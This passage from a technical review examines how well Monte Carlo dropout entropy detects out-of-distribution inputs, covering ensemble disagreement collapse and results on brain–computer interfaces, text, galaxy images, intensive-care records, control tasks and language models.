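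The evidence for the remedy is a picture, with no AUROC or count of the holes. Smith and Gal also warn that the remedy isn't guaranteed to work, because the pooled passes approximate the posterior well only if the posterior consists of many modes of roughly equal probability and training is about equally likely to reach each of them. People can also deliberately alter inputs to get low scores, and dropout makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

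### Does disagreement shrink as networks grow?

The ensemble remedy works only if separately trained networks disagree, and several recent studies have found that larger networks disagree less. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this "epistemic uncertainty collapse". Despite the similar name, it is different from feature collapse, since he also found it when combining random forests, which have no hidden features to overlap.

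The simplest example comes from grouping networks. Suppose four networks output (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mutual information is 0.69. If an engineer instead treats them as two pairs, each containing one network of each kind, both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5) and the mutual information between pairs is zero. The networks still disagree, but only within each pair, so comparing the pairs' averages can't reveal it.

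Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, arranged in groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell on SVHN images, and its AUROC slowly worsened. Predictive entropy would not have changed, because the average over all 24 networks is the same however they are grouped.

Kirsch then suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble internally, since each layer adds up the outputs of many units. Similarly, in the 100-unit example, the relative spread of the margin shrinks as more units agree. To look for this effect, he trained ensembles of ten small MNIST networks at several widths. As width increased, mutual information fell on familiar digits, ambiguous digits and clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Lower scores don't harm the ranking if the familiar images' scores also fall, and the AUROC for separating digits from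 clothing improved slightly with width for both mutual information and predictive entropy.

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports a similar shortage of epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian deep networks and concludes that it harms OOD detection. The effect may depend on the data, since according to Kirsch, the study found a significant deterioration on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

#### Recovering disagreement with masks

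If a wide network contains an ensemble, suitable masks should be able to extract it. Kirsch took one wide MNIST network and trained ten masks to differ as much as possible while keeping the training loss low. The ten masked networks recovered most of the mutual information of a real ensemble of the same width. Dropout masks are random rather than trained, but both methods get several predictions from one set of weights.

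Despite the greater disagreement between masks, their predictive entropy separated digits from clothing less well than the original network's softmax entropy. Kirsch speculates that the masks left out some of the useful weights. He also cautions that successful extraction doesn't prove that averaging inside the network caused the collapse.

#### Other kinds of network

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that disagreement between language models falls slowly as they grow, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size would therefore reduce disagreement by 17% to 37%. The models' avoidable error that ensembles fail to reveal falls faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of their total avoidable error.

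*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks trained on data made of linked items disagreed little even before the data shifted. Mutual information, which measures this disagreement, rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum, and the networks still agreed on shifted data where their errors grew.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives a theoretical reason to distrust disagreement between networks, whether it is large or small. If the training objective determines the prediction at an input, separately trained networks converge on that prediction, and their disagreement vanishes with enough training even though real uncertainty remains. If the objective doesn't determine the prediction, their disagreement reflects the scale the engineer chose for the random starting weights.

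All these results concern ensembles or other Bayesian networks, and none measures how dropout entropy changes with network size. Dropout differs from these methods because its masks keep adding randomness however long training continues. But the engineer chooses how much randomness to add, so the objection about arbitrary scale also applies to dropout.

### Is uncertainty about the label the wrong thing to measure?

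Li and colleagues argue that the failures above have a common cause, which is that entropy measures uncertainty about which training class to choose, not whether the input came from the training distribution. A network trained only on cars and trucks may confidently classify a dog as a truck because something in the dog matches the features that separate trucks from cars. The same mismatch explains the opposite error, high entropy on an ambiguous but familiar input.

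One study tested 14 image networks trained on ImageNet, using scores from single runs, including entropy. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. For striped textures, an unfamiliar class, the scores did no better than chance.

To find out whether a better score could fix this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier made mistakes on difficult sets. With features from the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data, its AUROC on unfamiliar ImageNet-like photographs was still more than 0.05 below a perfect 1. A non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot, and dropout in earlier layers uses information that the final features may have lost, so Li and colleagues go too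 far in calling this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the features.

One test of epistemic uncertainty used a Bayesian last layer instead of dropout. The layer classified features from a pretrained network as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As the training set grew, the distribution over the layer's weights narrowed, and its out-of-distribution detection worsened toward that of a single ordinary layer.

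Adding a class for "anything else" addresses the mismatch more directly, but only for the unfamiliar inputs the engineer anticipates. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

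Entropy can still be a useful score, although the critique explains why it isn't guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Uncertainty about the label often rises on unfamiliar images, which is why entropy reaches AUROCs well above 0.8 on several pairs of datasets. Li and colleagues themselves note that the maximum softmax probability remains highly competitive with more complicated detectors.

Some apparent failures also come from the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to the critique and describes its own findings as complementary. It traced a very poor result on one benchmark to a class that the benchmark counted as OOD even though the network had been trained on it. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The passes should agree confidently on a class that the network has learned, so a low score on a supposedly unfamiliar image may be due to a mistake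 in the benchmark rather than in the detector.

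## How does the score perform on medical, scientific and text data?

Averaging dropout passes doesn't reliably improve detection outside the standard image datasets. It improved detection on brain signals, although detection remained weak, and made it slightly worse on text. Nearly every uncertainty score, including predictive entropy from dropout, failed on hospital records.

### When a class is missing from training

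A simple way to create unfamiliar inputs is to leave one class out of training and include it in the test. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) did this for brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a device. Electrodes on the scalp measured voltages while people moved, or imagined moving, parts of the body. A network trained only on left hand, right hand and feet must assign a tongue movement to one of those three classes, so the device may carry out a command the user never gave.

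They used three public datasets with four classes each. For each person, they trained four networks, each with a different class left out, and tested each network on equal numbers of signals from the classes it had seen and the class it hadn't. The MC dropout score was the predictive entropy from 50 passes. The table gives the median AUROC for each of five of the seven detectors they compared.

| Dataset | People | Single run, softmax | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
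|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 | 9 | 0.547 | 0.597 | 0.542 | 0.530 | 0.538 |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 12 | 0.545 | 0.737 | 0.580 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Stieger2021 | 62 | 0.665 | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.632 |

MC dropout came first on two datasets and a close second on the third. Mulder and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results and estimated that MC dropout's AUROC was 0.074 higher than the single run's on average. The estimated gain was 0.042 on BNCI2014, 0.165 on Schirrmeister2017 and 0.015 on Stieger2021, so about three-quarters of the advantage comes from Schirrmeister2017, which has 12 people. Some of the advantage may also come from using entropy, because they do not say whether their softmax baseline uses entropy or the top probability.

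The score came first, but it still separates familiar from unfamiliar movements too poorly to be usable. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar movements would catch only about 10% of unfamiliar ones at an AUROC of 0.597, and 23% at 0.737. To catch 95% of unfamiliar movements, the device would have to ignore about 90% of familiar ones at the lower AUROC and 77% at the higher. In some runs, the AUROC was below 0.5. Mulder and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise in brain signals, which makes the network uncertain about familiar movements too, and they consider the problem unsolved.

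#### Text

Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, removed one class from each of three document collections. They removed the neutral tweets from SemEval, a set of tweets labelled negative, neutral or positive; the reviews rated 5 from a set of IMDB film reviews rated 1 to 10; and the stories about company acquisitions from a set of Reuters news stories on 48 topics.

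They trained small convolutional networks, most with a dropout rate of 0.5, and used ten passes for MC dropout. They reported the correlation between each score and whether a document came from the missing class, rather than AUROC. The table gives the absolute value of this correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| Score | SemEval | IMDB | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, network trained without dropout | 0.112 | 0.134 | 0.338 |
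| Softmax entropy, network trained with dropout | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.637 |
| Predictive entropy, ten dropout passes | 0.157 | 0.147 | 0.573 |
| Variance across the ten passes | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

Training with dropout made entropy a better detector on all three collections. Keeping dropout on at test time then made it slightly worse, though the difference on SemEval was negligible. The variance between passes was almost unrelated to novelty on IMDB and Reuters, so it was of little use for detection there.

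These correlations depend on the share of test documents that are novel, so they aren't comparable with AUROCs from other studies. As a rough guide, if half the documents were novel and the scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.573 would mean an AUROC of about 0.84, and 0.157 would mean about 0.59.

The dropout averages were also more confident than the single runs. On Reuters test documents, average entropy was 0.67 bits for a single run and 0.37 bits for ten averaged passes. The entropy of an averaged prediction can't be lower than the average entropy of the separate passes, so the passes must have been more confident, on average, than the single run. Van Landeghem and colleagues say this extra confidence made novel documents harder to recognise. They conclude that "predictive entropy" is the best score, but they also use the term for single runs, and a single run did better than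 dropout passes.

An earlier text experiment had a similar result. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) reports that Ovadia and colleagues trained on the 20 Newsgroups collection of online posts and found that an ordinary network did better than dropout on completely unfamiliar text.

#### Galaxies

In *Galaxy Morphology Classification*, Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a 34-layer network to sort telescope images of galaxies into nine shapes, using labels from volunteers. Their out-of-distribution images included 5,756 merging galaxies and 4,098 irregular ones. They compared an ordinary network with one trained with a different loss, IsoMaxPlus, and one that combined IsoMaxPlus with 50 dropout passes.

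IsoMaxPlus gives each class a learned prototype and uses the negative distance from an image's features to that prototype as the logit. The software multiplies the distances by 10 during training but not at test time. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from one of two class prototypes and 2 from the other. With the factor, softmax gives the nearer class a probability of 0.99995. Without it, the probability is 0.73, and the entropy rises from almost zero to 0.58. Distant images can therefore get higher entropies than close ones when the factor is removed.

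The new loss raised the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate by nearly 90%, relative to the ordinary network. The entropy histograms for familiar and unfamiliar galaxies overlapped much less than with the ordinary loss, and adding dropout preserved this separation. Prakash and colleagues say dropout also made the estimates more stable. But they did not test dropout with the ordinary loss, so the histograms can't show whether dropout passes would improve a standard classifier.

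In their results, the extra passes also didn't improve calibration, which is how well the probabilities match the actual accuracy. The average error fell from 0.0095 for the ordinary network to 0.0026 with the new loss, IsoMaxPlus, but rose slightly to 0.0033 when dropout was added.

### When the classes stay the same

In some classification tasks, no new class can appear. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used data from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they would die in hospital. Patients either die there or survive, so an unfamiliar input has to be an unusual patient or a faulty record. The data came from MIMIC-III, which covered 21,139 stays at a hospital in Boston, and eICU, which covered 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. For each stay, 588 numbers summarised measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure.

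With only two classes, entropy falls as the top probability rises, so the two rank inputs in exactly opposite orders and detect out-of-distribution inputs equally well. If predictive entropy beats the maximum softmax probability of the same network on a two-class task, the gain must come from dropout.

Ulmer and colleagues computed predictive entropy, mutual information and the standard deviation of the predictions across passes. On MIMIC-III, the dropout network predicted deaths about as well as an ordinary one, with AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.847 respectively. The researchers then tested the networks on three kinds of unfamiliar data.

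#### Corrupted measurements

The first test multiplied one randomly chosen number out of the 588 by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test patient's record, and was repeated for 100 different choices of number. A good detector's AUROC should rise as the corruption gets worse. For MC dropout and most of the other methods, it fell to much worse than chance, which means the corrupted records tended to get lower uncertainty than the originals.

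This is the overconfidence of ReLU networks on extreme inputs, in a form that a wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point could cause.

#### New groups of patients

The second test left a group of patients out of training and treated it as unfamiliar. Medical professionals helped choose the groups, which were defined by age, ethnicity, gender, diagnosis and type of admission. MC dropout recognised only newborns as unfamiliar, the group that differed from the other patients on the largest share of the measurements. Every other method also recognised only newborns, including two that model the patient data directly instead of using a classifier's uncertainty.

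Some of these failures may be harmless. Many patients in the missing groups looked much like patients in the training data, and there is no reason for a network to be less certain about a woman than about a man if the same measurements predict death in both. But the networks predicted deaths noticeably worse among emergency and urgent admissions in MIMIC-III, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74, and their uncertainty scores were still barely better than guessing at identifying this group. Ulmer and colleagues warn that several patients might have to be treated before anyone noticed the decline in performance.

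#### Another set of hospitals

Finally, they trained on one database and tested on the other. The two databases hardly overlapped when plotted in the same space, and the methods that directly model the data were best at detecting the change. MC dropout did slightly better than most classifiers in one direction but not the other, so they attributed the result to chance features of the training data and the weights. The classifiers predicted deaths well on both databases, so a doctor might not want this data flagged, but an engineer checking for differences in equipment would.

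#### Why averaging did so little

Ulmer and colleagues explain the failures by the shape of a classifier's decision regions. A classifier divides the space of possible patients into regions that can extend without limit, and its predictions are confident nearly everywhere except close to a boundary. Different dropout masks move the boundary slightly, so averaging the resulting predictions widens the uncertain strip around it, but predictions stay confident in most of the space beyond the data.

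An anchored ensemble and a variational Bayesian network did better on corrupted measurements. The anchored ensemble keeps its networks different from one another by penalising each one for moving away from its own randomly drawn set of weights. Its AUROC for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III was 0.837, 0.010 below an ordinary ensemble's. The variational network's AUROC on the same task was only 0.628, so its uncertainty probably came from a failure to fit the data.

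#### Simulated control tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart and to control a pendulum, then changed physical quantities such as gravity or the pole's length. They tested detectors on changed versions of these tasks in which the agents failed.

These networks output estimated rewards or the strength of an action, not class probabilities, so the score was the standard deviation across passes instead of predictive entropy. Averaged over five trials, the AUROC of MC dropout was between 0.69 and 0.71 on three versions of the cart task and between 0.61 and 0.68 on three versions of the pendulum. An ensemble reached 0.77 and 0.88 on the cart task but no more than 0.60 on the pendulum. The comparison is rough because Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro report the two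 methods on different versions. There is no single-pass baseline, since a standard deviation across passes requires more than one.

The cart task may limit every such detector. The agent receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, but not the strength of gravity. A single observation under five times normal gravity can therefore be identical to a familiar one. Only a detector that looks at how observations change over time could tell them apart.

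### Outputs with many tokens or pixels

An ordinary classifier gives one set of probabilities per input, and so one entropy. A language model gives a set of probabilities for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and a segmentation network gives one for every pixel. Deciding whether the whole input is unfamiliar therefore requires combining many entropies into one score.

Computing the entropy over all possible answers isn't practical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion answers of just two tokens. The simplest alternative is to add up the entropies of the tokens, but the sum grows with length. An answer of 100 tokens with 0.1 nats each scores 10 nats, while an answer of five tokens with 1.5 nats each scores only 7.5, even though the model was far less certain about each token of the shorter answer.

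Averaging entropy over tokens corrects for text length but can hide a single important word. If 99 tokens have an entropy of 0.1 and one has an entropy of 3, the average is 0.13. The maximum would catch that token, but it could also raise a false alarm over one unusual word in a long, familiar text.

Averaging entropy over a pixel map causes the same problem. Suppose an unfamiliar animal covers 2% of a street scene with an entropy of 1.5 per pixel, and the other pixels have 0.05. The average is about 0.08. Networks are often uncertain along the edges of familiar objects too, as Zeevi and colleagues saw at the borders of tissue in medical scans. A familiar but crowded street with 10% of its pixels on such edges, at 0.7 each, averages about 0.12, which is higher than the scene with the animal. If the engineer only needs to know which part of the image is unfamiliar, it may be better to keep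 the map and apply a threshold to each pixel.

Dropout also adds a complication when a model generates text. If each pass generates its own answer, the answers soon diverge, and averaging their probabilities at the same token position makes no sense. One solution is to generate a single answer with dropout off, run every dropout pass over that text, and average the probabilities at each position. Each pass should use the same dropout mask for every token if it is meant to represent one plausible network.

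Even then, the entropy of the tokens measures uncertainty about wording as well as content. A model may split its probability between "doctor" and "physician" even when there is no uncertainty about the answer's meaning. This resembles the problem of ambiguous digits, but it is more common because almost every sentence can be worded in several ways.

#### A dropout detector for language models that does not use entropy

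Developers train many current language models without dropout, so an engineer would have to add random masks after training. The evidence that this works comes mainly from regression problems, not from the entropy of generated text.

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, use dropout in a different way. They measure how many units they have to remove from a layer before the model's answer changes. The idea is that a specialised model stores knowledge of its own field redundantly, so its answers to familiar questions should survive more damage. The detector works as follows:

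1. Get the model's answer with every unit in place.
2. List the 30 units in one layer that were most active on the last token.
3. Remove five more of them at a time, and ask a second language model after each step whether the new answer still means the same.
4. Record the share of the layer's units removed when the meaning changes. A small share is a sign of an unfamiliar question.
5. Compare that share with those for a set of familiar questions to get a p-value.
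6. Repeat for three layers, combine the p-values, and flag the question if the result is below a threshold.

For example, if four of 99 familiar comparison questions changed as easily as the new one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. In theory, a threshold of 0.05 flags at most 5% of familiar questions. The actual rate stayed within its limit for one model but exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds for the other.

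Gupta and colleagues tested two medical models based on Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for eye medicine and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The unfamiliar questions came from a COVID-19 collection and from medical entrance exams. AUROC was 0.83 and 0.91 for EYE-LLaMA, and 0.95 and 0.96 for MentaLLaMA.

These figures are much higher than those for dropout entropy on brain signals, but they do not show that this detector is better than entropy, because Gupta and colleagues compared it only with simpler versions of itself. One of those comparisons is puzzling. With a single layer of EYE-LLaMA and the COVID-19 questions, the AUROC was 0.53 for the raw score and 0.77 for its p-value. Converting scores to p-values with a fixed set of comparison questions can't reverse the order of any two inputs, so it should hardly change the AUROC. The gap may come from how the two versions treat questions whose answer never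 changed.

### Do accuracy and the number of classes matter?

Mulder and colleagues found that, within each of three brain-signal datasets, networks that separated the familiar classes better also tended to be better at detecting the missing class with MC dropout entropy. The rank correlation was 0.56 on BNCI2014, 0.43 on Schirrmeister2017 and 0.83 on Stieger2021. They infer that detection will improve as classifiers improve, but the correlation might also arise because some people produce clearer signals, which would help with both tasks.

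The relationship is weaker between datasets. Networks trained on Schirrmeister2017 were the best at telling familiar movements apart, with an average AUROC of 0.958 against 0.837 on BNCI2014, but the single-run baseline detected missing classes equally badly on both. Mulder and colleagues suspect that the many electrodes in Schirrmeister2017 added noise. They also note that Stieger2021, where most detectors did best, had three to four times as many recordings per class for each person.

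The text results fit the pattern too. With dropout passes, the Reuters classifier was right 93% of the time and had by far the strongest link between entropy and novelty, while the classifiers for tweets and film ratings were right only 57% and 41% of the time. But the missing class was also easier to recognise in the Reuters collection. Van Landeghem and colleagues chose to leave out a Reuters topic that rarely overlaps with others, whereas a neutral tweet or a rating of 5 lies between two familiar classes. The networks trained on patient records also predicted deaths fairly well, so good predictions on familiar data are not enough for the score to work.

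The number of classes has no consistent effect on detection. When Mulder and colleagues trained on two classes instead of three, MC dropout got significantly worse on Stieger2021 and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. Among the text collections, detection was best on the one with the most classes, but that collection also had the most accurate classifier and the most distinctive missing class.

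Detection can also depend on which class is left out of training. On Stieger2021, the detectors recognised rest and movements of both hands more easily than movements of one hand. The signals for the left and right hands are roughly mirror images, so a network trained on one has already learned something close to the other. Which class was easier to detect also varied with the score. On Schirrmeister2017, rest was easier to detect than the left hand when Mulder and colleagues pooled all the methods, but MC dropout did better on hand movements.
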